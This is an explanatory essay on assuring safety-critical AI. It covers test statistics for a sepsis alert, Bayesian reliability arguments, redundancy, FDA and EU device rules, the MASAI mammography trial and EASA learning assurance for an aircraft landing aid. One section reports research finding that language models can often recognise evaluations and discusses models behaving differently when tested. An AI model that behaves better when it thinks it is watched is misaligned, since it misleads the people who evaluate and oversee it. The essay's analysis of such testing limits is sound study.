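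Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered the message still valid. They objected to readers attributing a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made long simulated tests feasible, but these tests raised the question of whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were correct.

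These arguments concerned conventional software. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that evidence from operation matters even more with machine learning, because most established methods of assurance cannot be applied to it. The developer of an AI flight system therefore has to rely more on testing than developers of earlier systems did, although testing can provide no more assurance than it could before.

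### Sensitivity measured on 100 patients

Diagnostic systems fail much more often than flight controls, so a test of ordinary size can measure their failure rate. If an alert flags 90 of 100 septic patients, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 patients would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For 90 out of 100, Wilson's method, a standard one, gives a range of roughly 83% to 94%. A hospital comparing this alert with a rival that flagged 86 of 100 therefore has little reason to prefer either.

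Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many patients. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within three percentage points either way takes nearly 400 patients with sepsis. If one inpatient in twenty develops sepsis, the tester has to collect about 7,700 records, since patients without sepsis provide no information about sensitivity.

Small samples are most misleading in subgroups. Suppose ten of the 100 septic patients were pregnant and the alert flagged all ten. Its maker could truthfully advertise 100% sensitivity in pregnancy. But an alert with a true sensitivity of 74% would flag ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so by the zero-failure rule the result only excludes sensitivities below about 74%. The alert might still miss one in four pregnant patients with sepsis. To support a claim of at least 95% sensitivity, it would have to flag 59 out of 59.

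Small subgroups can also look bad by chance. If the true sensitivity is 90% everywhere and the developer examines 20 separate groups of ten patients, on average one or two groups will show 70% or less. Choosing the important groups before the test, and collecting enough patients in each, avoids both false reassurance and false alarms. A single hospital may take many years to see 59 pregnant patients with sepsis, so the developer or a group of hospitals that pool their records is better placed to do this work.

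### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer takes ten sets of readings from each of 30 septic patients and counts 300 trials. Readings from the same patient resemble each other, and if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the usual formula for clustered samples makes the 300 trials equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Fifty-five successes exclude only failure rates above about 5%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between failures can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

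The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. Imagine a camera system that finds the runway on 3,000 approaches out of 3,000, all in clear weather. The rule supports a failure rate below 0.1%. If an airline makes a tenth of its approaches in rain and the system fails on all of those, the system's failure rate in service will be 10%. Testing more approaches in clear weather would not reveal this. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that nobody knew how to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

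The system must also stay the same during testing. A repair made after a failure may introduce a worse fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no obvious way to gain confidence in the repair except by running the new version for a long time without failure. A developer that updates its model every month may therefore never have a long record for the version it is selling.

Finally, the tester has to know the right answers. For sepsis these usually come from clinicians' diagnoses in the record, and they may be wrong in either direction:

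- Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the alert flags 95 of them, but the record wrongly labels ten other patients as septic and the alert flags only one of those. Its measured sensitivity is 96 out of 110, or 87%, when the true figure is 95%.
- Suppose instead that the alert flags 80 of the 100, and that clinicians never diagnose ten of the 20 it misses. The measured figure is then 80 out of 90, or 89%, when the true one is 80%.

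A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong number.

It is also hard to assess whether a safety system was right to intervene. If an automatic brake stops a car and nothing happens, the brake may have prevented a crash or stopped the car for no reason. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that assessors have to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, and that the reconstruction depends on a model. A sepsis alert that prompts early antibiotics raises the same difficulty, because the treatment may be why the patient stays well.

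### Models that can recognise a test

With general-purpose language models, tests can also differ from use because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from each group at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now more than a year old, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

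The experiment measured recognition, and a model that can recognise a test may still behave the same way in real use. The zero-failure rule cannot show whether it does. If a hospital's assistant is more careful with prompts that look like examination questions, 299 correct answers to such prompts don't show how reliably it handles ordinary requests. Testers can reduce the problem by using real requests in the ordinary hospital software, but they then have to establish the right answers themselves.

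### Counting evidence from before the test

The zero-failure rule treats the test as the only evidence. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which is how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. When failures are rare, the prior can largely determine the answer, and few people could honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate.

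Conservative Bayesian inference needs only beliefs that the assessor can justify, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design target". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao and colleagues work through an example with self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, and the developer aims to be 100 times safer. The assessor is 90% confident that the developer has met this goal and wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10% on a car only just worse than a human driver, because that is the unacceptable car hardest to detect by testing.

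The assessor's odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of the car, and they need to be 19 to 1. A car just worse than a human has about a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car that meets the target almost certainly will. So 69 million death-free miles would roughly double the odds, to the required 19 to 1. The zero-failure rule would require 275 million. An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need 476 million, so the method can make approval harder as well as easier.

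For aircraft, the same calculation reduces the testing needed, but not by enough to make it practical. If an assessor were 90% confident that a flight system fails less than once in 100 billion hours, and wanted to be 95% confident that it fails no more than once in a billion, the system would still have to run for about 750 million hours without failure, or some 86,000 years.

The method also requires good grounds for the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development process that had succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. Someone who started with no opinion of the process should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successful projects, all similar to the new one. If success means ultra-high reliability, nobody is likely to know whether the earlier eight achieved it.

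When a developer claims an extremely low accident probability, even a small chance that the claim is wrong can greatly raise the overall risk. Strigini (2025), in slides for an engineering workshop, gives the example of a claimed probability of one in ten million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the real figure is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. He suggests looking for a backup claim that would hold even if the main argument failed. If the developer can show that the risk would then be at most one in 10,000, the overall figure falls to about one in 100,000. Strengthening the backup claim may therefore be more useful than refining the main one.

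Updates also weaken prior evidence. In the car example, suppose the first version has driven its 69 million miles and the developer releases a second. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million death-free miles. If she is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did. The first version needed fewer because its assessment started from 90% confidence that it would meet a very demanding target, which is a stronger starting point than 80% confidence that the second version is no worse than the first.

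Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for one question can give an overoptimistic answer to another, so a prior is conservative only for a particular question. Missing detail in the records can also make an answer overoptimistic. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", the assessor would not know how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that even cautious-looking ways of using such a log can give dangerously optimistic results. The operator often keeps this log, so before the system enters service, the system's developer should specify what the log must contain.

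### Redundancy

Engineers can also combine several systems so that one failure does no harm. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, each wrong on one input in a million. If the programs fail independently, two or more will be wrong on the same input about three times in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, and testers could calculate this rate by measuring only the individual programs.

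Without independence, the failure probability could be anything from zero to about 1% per hour. The experimental evidence is against independence. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Two sepsis models from different companies might both miss patients whose blood results arrive late.

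Measuring joint failures directly brings back the original problem. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. Experiments show that redundancy improves reliability, so it is still worth having, but the developer should not claim the full benefit of independence. The case for redundancy is strongest when the backup works quite differently from the main system, such as a simple device that cuts power when a temperature passes a fixed limit.

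### Limits on use

Another response is to rely less on the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite early-1990s guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could claim a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the required reliability. A tester can support a claim of one in 10,000 by running about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure, which is a large but feasible test.

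A power company could treat an AI controller the same way by letting it adjust the grid only within limits that conventional equipment enforces. This assumes the limits cover the dangerous cases and the equipment works when the AI fails. A human supervisor can serve as the separate safeguard only if the company has evidence that the supervisor would notice the error in time.

### Gradual exposure

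An operator can also start small and expand as experience accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose a way to do this while keeping the risk acceptable at every stage. An earlier formula by Littlewood and Strigini shows why the size of each step matters. For someone with no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 10,000 hours without failure, that probability is 99% for the next 100 hours but only 50% for the next 10,000.

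The staged authorisation that Britain's National Commission recommended would apply the same idea to medical AI. Suppose each of five hospitals records 60 septic patients in the first stage and the alert flags 54 of them. One hospital's result gives an interval of about 80% to 95% for the alert's detection rate, while the pooled result, 270 out of 300, gives 86% to 93%. Pooling assumes that the hospitals are alike and use the same version of the alert.

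Gradual exposure also depends on staff noticing and reporting failures, and on later stages resembling earlier ones. A year of safe landings in Arizona is little evidence that a camera system will work in snow. A regulator can limit the early risk by restricting the number of patients or flights, but the evidence then arrives more slowly.

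## What developers of medical AI must show and disclose

The law determines which claims the developer of a sepsis alert has to support. The developer can use statistics to calculate how many patients it needs to support a claim about sensitivity. In the United States, a developer can often sell a medical AI system after showing that it is comparable to a device already on the market, even if no hospital has yet used the new system to care for patients.

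### A submission to the FDA

If the alert is a medical device and falls outside the exemption for software whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves, the developer first writes down its intended use, meaning what it is for, who will use it and on which patients. "Helps hospital staff identify adult inpatients at risk of sepsis" commits the company to less than "diagnoses sepsis". A narrow statement is easier to support with evidence, but a hospital that also wants to use the alert on children cannot rely on that evidence.

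A device's intended use helps determine its risk class. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists Class I for low risk, Class II for moderate risk and Class III for high risk. Makers of devices in all three classes must register with the FDA, report adverse events and follow quality rules. A Class III device generally also needs premarket approval, for which the developer must produce clinical evidence. Most AI devices so far have been Class II, and most reached the market through a lighter procedure called 510(k).

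In a 510(k) submission the developer names a "predicate", a device already legally on sale, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of question about safety and effectiveness, and if the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. An invented comparison for the sepsis alert might look like this:

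| | Alert already on sale | New alert | What the developer has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag adult inpatients at risk of sepsis | The same | Nothing, if the patients and users match |
| Inputs | Six measurements | 200 items from the record | What happens when items are missing or late |
| Model | A formula that a doctor could work through | A neural network | Why a model that nobody can follow raises no new safety question |
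| Sensitivity in testing | 80% | 82% | Whether the two tests used similar patients |

The last row can be misleading. If the new alert was tested on more patients who were already very ill, and so easier to spot, its 82% may be a worse result than the 80%.

The submission also describes the test data and the software, and contains the proposed labelling, including the instructions for use. If the alert connects to the internet, the developer must add a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The developer may also include a predetermined change control plan, which covers specified later updates.

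A new kind of device may have no suitable predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the developer can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a class for it. The FDA can then set "special controls", requirements for that type of device, and later developers can use the first product as their predicate. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), software that analyses images from a swallowed camera, for example, has been in Class II since December 2023, with special controls that address algorithm failure, false positives and other risks.

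### What "substantially equivalent" leaves unknown

Clearance means the FDA has examined the comparison and accepted it. If nobody has shown that the older alert helps patients, clearing the new one does not show that the new one helps them either. Small losses can also add up. Suppose reviewers accept any alert whose sensitivity is within three percentage points of its predicate's. If the first alert catches 85% of septic patients and each later product is three points worse than the one before, the fifth successor catches 70%, even though reviewers accepted every comparison. A special control that set a minimum sensitivity for every product would prevent this.

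The comparison may also reveal little about what happens on a ward. Many developers run retrospective studies, which use stored records. Such a study can show that the alert would have flagged a patient at two in the morning, but not whether a nurse would have come or earlier antibiotics would have helped. A prospective study, which follows new patients under a plan fixed in advance, can include the staff's response. A study at several sites can show whether performance varies between hospitals. The FDA has been working on two general guidance documents, one on when a 510(k) submission should include clinical data and one on how to choose a predicate, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed both as unfinished.

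The European Union's procedure, called conformity assessment, puts more weight on the device's own clinical evidence. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into a class that the manufacturer cannot certify alone. The manufacturer hires a notified body, an organization approved by a national authority for this work, to audit its quality system and review its technical file. The file must include a clinical evaluation with evidence that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. That evidence can be retrospective, and the manufacturer may use data from another product if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent. European buyers may also see less of the assessment's results, because the regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants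 and the highest-risk class.

### The guidance on AI devices is still a draft

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance specifically for AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), it covers the contents of a marketing submission and the design, deployment and maintenance of the device. It also addresses bias, transparency and monitoring after sale.

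The FDA had not finalised this guidance by October 2026. It had given the guidance second priority for the 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said staff were still considering comments on the draft, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. On 1 October the agency made the guidance a top priority for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

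FDA guidance does not bind developers, even when it is final, but it describes what reviewers expect to see. Tarver said in April that developers must train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, and should validate them in that population. A hospital cannot assume that every device on the market meets this standard, so it has to check how the developer trained and validated the device.

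### How much evidence authorised devices have

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, the first in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most were in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and none appeared to use generative AI, which produces text or images.

Windecker and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public summaries for 903 of these devices. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that there had been none for 218 (24%). Of the 505 devices with a study, 41 had a prospective study and 12 had a randomised one. In an older review, *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) found no public report of testing at more than one site for 93 of the 130 devices authorised from 2015 to 2020. The number of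 devices has grown about elevenfold since, so that proportion may no longer hold.

Both reviews relied on public documents, and a developer may have sent the FDA a study that its summary omits. The evidence could therefore be better than these figures suggest, but hospitals can't consider studies that weren't made public when they choose a product.

AI-enabled medical devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). The short study matched 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

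This is a reason for concern, but it does not show that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because they sell more units or have more staff looking for faults. An "AI-enabled device" can also be a whole scanner or heart monitor, which its maker may recall for a fault unrelated to the AI. The timing of recalls is hard to interpret too, because these data could include only early recalls of devices authorised in the summer of 2024. Finally, a recall requires somebody to notice the problem, so a sepsis alert that misses one patient in three may never appear in the records.

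### The MASAI trial

The evidence for AI in breast screening is much stronger. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could take over part of that work. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Because the assignment was random, any difference in results too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the method of reading.

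AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes a study of women aged 40 to 74 who attended the national screening programme. In the AI group, a commercial product scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

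The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. A test on stored images often cannot count such cancers, because it needs to know what happened to women whose mammograms looked normal. The final results, published in January 2026, were:

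| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier reports from the trial showed that screening with AI support found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

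The trial found a 12% lower rate of interval cancers with AI, and several news reports said that AI had reduced them by that much. But the difference is between only about 82 cancers and 93, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 19% more. The trial tested for "non-inferiority", meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correctly reports the result in those terms. AusDoc also gives reductions of 27% in interval cancers of certain more aggressive types and 21% in large tumours, but these figures are based on even fewer cases.

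The higher sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. The medical reference service epocrates gives a p-value of 0.031, so a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally sensitive. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught at a later stage, so finding them early could help. Others may have grown too slowly to ever harm the woman. Two years of follow-up cannot distinguish these cases, and the trial was not designed to show whether fewer women die with AI support.

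The trial also doesn't show how well the software would work elsewhere. It tested one AI product in one country, with images from one maker's mammography machines and fairly experienced radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so an American clinic has no second reading to drop and cannot expect to save 44% of the work. Scores may also differ between machines. If another maker's machine produced slightly fainter images and the software gave fewer of them a 10, fewer women would get a second reader, possibly without anyone noticing.

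Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider AI-supported screening. Swedish charitable and government funds supported the study, which gives it some independence from the company that sells the software. A hospital elsewhere has good reason to start with a product tested this way, but still has to check the product on its own machines and patients.

### What reaches the buyer

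A hospital that wants evidence can start with the device's 510(k) summary, which the FDA publishes in a database. The summary names the predicate device, describes the new device and outlines the testing. Instead of a summary, the developer may file a statement promising to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks in writing. The device's labelling gives the instructions, warnings and intended use. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that the labelling also describe the model, its data, its performance and its known limits.

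None of this covers software that is not a medical device, so in December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2023) announced transparency requirements for predictive algorithms supplied with certified electronic health record software. More than 96% of American hospitals used such software. The requirements were meant to let clinicians judge whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

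The required facts were called "source attributes", and people often compared the list to a nutrition label. For a predictive tool they included:

- the intended patients and users, and uses the developer warned against
- the data behind the model and the inputs it needs
- any testing on outside data, with the performance figures
- how the developer checked for unfairness
- how often the developer would update and recheck the model.

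The rule set no minimum performance. It also required this information only for tools that came with the certified software, as the law firm Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A sepsis alert that a hospital bought separately could come without the information. Where the rule applied, a buyer could read in one place, for example, that the test hospitals got blood results back within an hour, if the developer had recorded it.

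In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to remove these requirements. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, which appeared on 28 October 2026, kept many other certification requirements that ONC had wanted to drop, but removed the source attributes and a related duty to manage the risks of predictive tools from 28 December 2026. One reason was that developers had told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

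Low use of the lists is weak evidence that the information was useless. A nurse answering an alarm has no time to read about training data, and she gains little from it if the hospital's purchasing team has already read it. If three people at a hospital with 3,000 clinicians study the list before signing a contract, they are only 0.1% of the users but can protect every patient. ONC would have a better argument if purchasing teams had also ignored the lists.

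Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change would leave them to vet AI tools themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. HHS estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion in regulatory costs. ONC's own analysis assumes developers will invest the savings in new technology, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), so prices are unlikely to fall for buyers. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

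The change matters most for predictive tools that are also exempt from device regulation. To keep that exemption, their developers must still let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, but certification will no longer require a standard set of performance figures. A hospital that wants those figures will have to ask for them in its contract, and the old list is a good starting point.

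### Whether to demand more proof before sale

Developers argue that heavier requirements would keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access, discourage investment and let foreign competitors take the lead in medical AI. The Chamber, which represents device makers among many other businesses, accepts that rules can also be too weak, since it says they can be badly calibrated "in either direction". Others hold that the FDA's existing powers are adequate and flexible enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that several types of AI radiology software had been under consideration for an exemption from 510(k) review.

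In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If that result carried over, a programme that screens a million women a year would miss the chance to find about 1,400 cancers at screening if it waited one more year to adopt the AI. Such trials are slow. The first women joined MASAI in 2021 and the final results came in 2026, by which time a developer may well have replaced the model. A small company could run out of money while it waited for results.

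But nobody could have made this calculation without the trial. Waiting harms patients only if the tool works, and results from stored images do not settle whether it does. American clinics learned this after widely adopting older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared readings for more than 300,000 women and found that radiologists were no more accurate with the software. Modern systems work differently and MASAI's results are much better, but the earlier products had also seemed promising before clinics bought them.

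The amount of proof required can reasonably depend on how much harm an error would do and how easily someone would catch it. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to rate each device by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The developer would first test the device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour outside the clinic, then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, using anything from a test on past patients' data to a randomised trial.

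The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. This would bring products to patients sooner but move part of the burden from developers to hospitals, which hold the records of what happened. The approach is better suited to tools whose errors are easy to see, such as one that drafts a letter for the doctor who saw the patient, than to a sepsis alert, because a missed patient produces no alarm for anyone to question.

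Some of the missing evidence on the alert would take months to collect. If five hospitals each see 20 septic patients a month, the developer could run the alert silently on their live records and have 300 cases in three months, enough for a fairly precise estimate of its sensitivity there. To find out whether nurses respond to it, the hospitals would still have to switch it on, ideally on some wards before others so that they can compare patients' outcomes.

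## What developers of aviation AI must show and disclose

The MASAI researchers could compare two ways of reading mammograms by counting the cancers each missed. An aircraft developer cannot show by testing alone that catastrophic failures are rare enough, because the limit is about one in a billion flight hours and no feasible test lasts that long. Aviation regulators therefore also examine how the developer built the system. They have decades of experience doing this with conventional software, but very little with trained models.

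Suppose a company makes a camera system that helps airliners land. A neural network finds the runway in the picture and works out how far the aircraft is from the correct path of descent. The system then steers through the autopilot while the pilots supervise. At 60 metres above the ground, the pilots take over and land by hand, or climb away if they cannot see the runway. The company claims that the system works on 12 named runways, in daylight, with at least five kilometres' visibility and no snow on the ground. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

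### From hazard to tested code

The developer of any airborne system first asks what would happen if each of its functions failed. For large airliners, the answer determines an assurance level:

| Category of failure | Typical worst effect | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | A | About 1 in a billion |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew that can no longer cope reliably | B | About 1 in 10 million |
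| Major | A much heavier workload for the crew | C | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Minor | A slightly heavier workload | D | About 1 in 1,000 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | E | None |

Engineers can use the record of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail. Software fails when it meets a situation its designers got wrong, not because it wears out, so regulators do not ask developers to measure a failure rate for it. Instead, the assurance level determines how thoroughly developers must look for mistakes. DO-178C, the usual standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

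Much of this work consists of linking requirements to code and tests. A requirement might be that a warning must sound if the aircraft descends below 150 metres with its wheels up and its flaps set for landing. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements, programmers write code for each one, and testers write tests from the requirements without relying on the code. A reviewer can then trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any line of code back to the reason for it. At levels A to C, the developer also measures how much of the code the tests have run. If no test runs a piece of code, either a requirement is missing or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

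### Where a trained model breaks the chain

A developer can write "find the runway" as a requirement, but nobody can break it down into detailed requirements for millions of pixels. A neural network multiplies and adds numbers in much the same way whatever the picture contains, and a reviewer cannot trace any one of those numbers to a requirement.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, describe the same gap in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

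Measuring how much code the tests have run is not a useful way to judge how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Processing a single picture of a runway may run nearly every instruction in the network, so a developer could accurately report almost complete coverage after one test without having checked how the network performs in fog.

The company needs new methods only for the trained part of the system. It can still trace the aircraft's needs down to the requirements for the camera system, and it can use ordinary methods for the software that loads the picture and sends commands to the autopilot.

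### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. This is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and performs adequately on new data. The account below follows Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper (March 2024), which is guidance for developers who expect to seek approval. EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval.

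The developer first describes the intended function and the operational domain. EASA also asks for a more detailed description of the operating conditions for the trained part, called the operational design domain. For the landing aid, this would add conditions that matter only to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The range allowed for one condition can depend on another. For example, the developer might accept a low sun when the runway is dry but exclude it when the runway is wet and reflects the light.

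These definitions affect everything that follows. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a preprint posted in November 2025, found that EASA gave no further guidance on them, so it offers a method for writing them.

The developer must then set requirements for the data, stating how accurate the pictures and labels must be, where they may come from, and how it will prevent corruption. It must also show that the data are complete, meaning that they cover the whole domain, and representative, meaning that conditions appear in the right proportions.

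A developer can check completeness by dividing the domain into cells and counting the pictures in each. With 12 runways, five bands of distance, four of visibility, four positions of the sun and three states of the runway surface, the landing aid's domain has 2,880 cells. At 100 pictures per cell, the developer would need 288,000. A developer with a million pictures could still have empty cells if it took most of them around noon in good weather.

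The developer then splits the data into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the model, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set for the final check. EASA wants no data point from the test set to appear in either of the others. This rule may be too weak for video, since two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. The developer would do better to keep all frames from a flight in one set.

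Before training, the developer records the type of model, the measures of success and the results it expects. It must also confirm that the model will not go on learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do. And it has to state a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error rate in development and its error rate in use. One formula that EASA gives is

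gap < √[(*d* × ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*],

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the family of models, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If *d* is one million, which is modest for a network that reads images, then 100 million pictures guarantee only that the gap is below 23 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models without an unreasonable amount of data.

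A large test set can give a much tighter limit that does not depend on complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate measured on 10,000 independent test pictures is within about 1.4 percentage points of the model's true error rate, with 95% confidence. This limit is still far from what a landing needs, and it applies only if the test pictures resemble those the aircraft will encounter.

After training, the developer runs the model on the test set and checks its stability and robustness. It tests stability by making small changes to the pictures, such as adding camera noise, and robustness by using fog, snow, pictures from outside the domain and pictures designed to fool the network. If the developer improves the model in response to poor results, it may need a new test set, because it has used the old one to make design decisions.

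EASA also wants performance results for every pair of conditions. The landing aid has 287 such pairs, which is more manageable than 2,880. But the system might fail only when a low sun and a wet surface occur together on one particular runway. The results for each pair would average this failure with many good landings, so the developer still needs test data that cover the whole domain.

The tested model then has to run on an aircraft computer, which usually has less memory than the machines used for training, so the developer may remove parts of the network or store its numbers less precisely. EASA asks the developer to assess the effect of these changes, run the test set again on the converted model, and test the model with the actual camera. Graphics processors add a further difficulty because existing aviation guidance does not cover their peculiarities.

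Finally, the system must record data in service so that the developer can monitor its performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. Performance may change even if the model does not, for example if an airport repaints its markings or builds a taxiway that looks like a runway from the air.

If the company adds a thirteenth runway, it may need a new approval. It could reuse its description of the model's architecture, but it would have to revisit the limits of the domain, collect and label new pictures, and repeat the performance tests. A company that starts from a network someone else trained also needs its own test data. It can rely on the supplier's documents for some of the training evidence, but has to fill any gaps itself.

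Developers generally show this evidence to regulators in confidence, and aviation has no counterpart to the FDA's public summaries of AI devices. Airlines receive manuals that state the limits on use. Under Issue 02, developers should tell pilots that they are dealing with an AI system and whether it records data about them. Developers must also identify what new skills pilots need and which old ones they might lose.

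### How far EASA will go at first

The main reason to doubt learning assurance is that nobody has much experience with it. Tracing requirements to code cannot prove that software is safe either, but airlines have flown software developed this way for decades. EASA acknowledges this difference in experience, and Issue 02 limits initial approvals in aircraft to levels C and D for models trained on labelled examples and to level D for models that learn from unlabelled data.

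This caution can delay safety improvements. EASA says that some AI applications allow improvements that conventional methods could not achieve, and a landing aid might prevent accidents at airports with no radio guidance. But, as with AI in breast screening, nobody can weigh that benefit without evidence that the system works. Experience at level C could help to provide that evidence.

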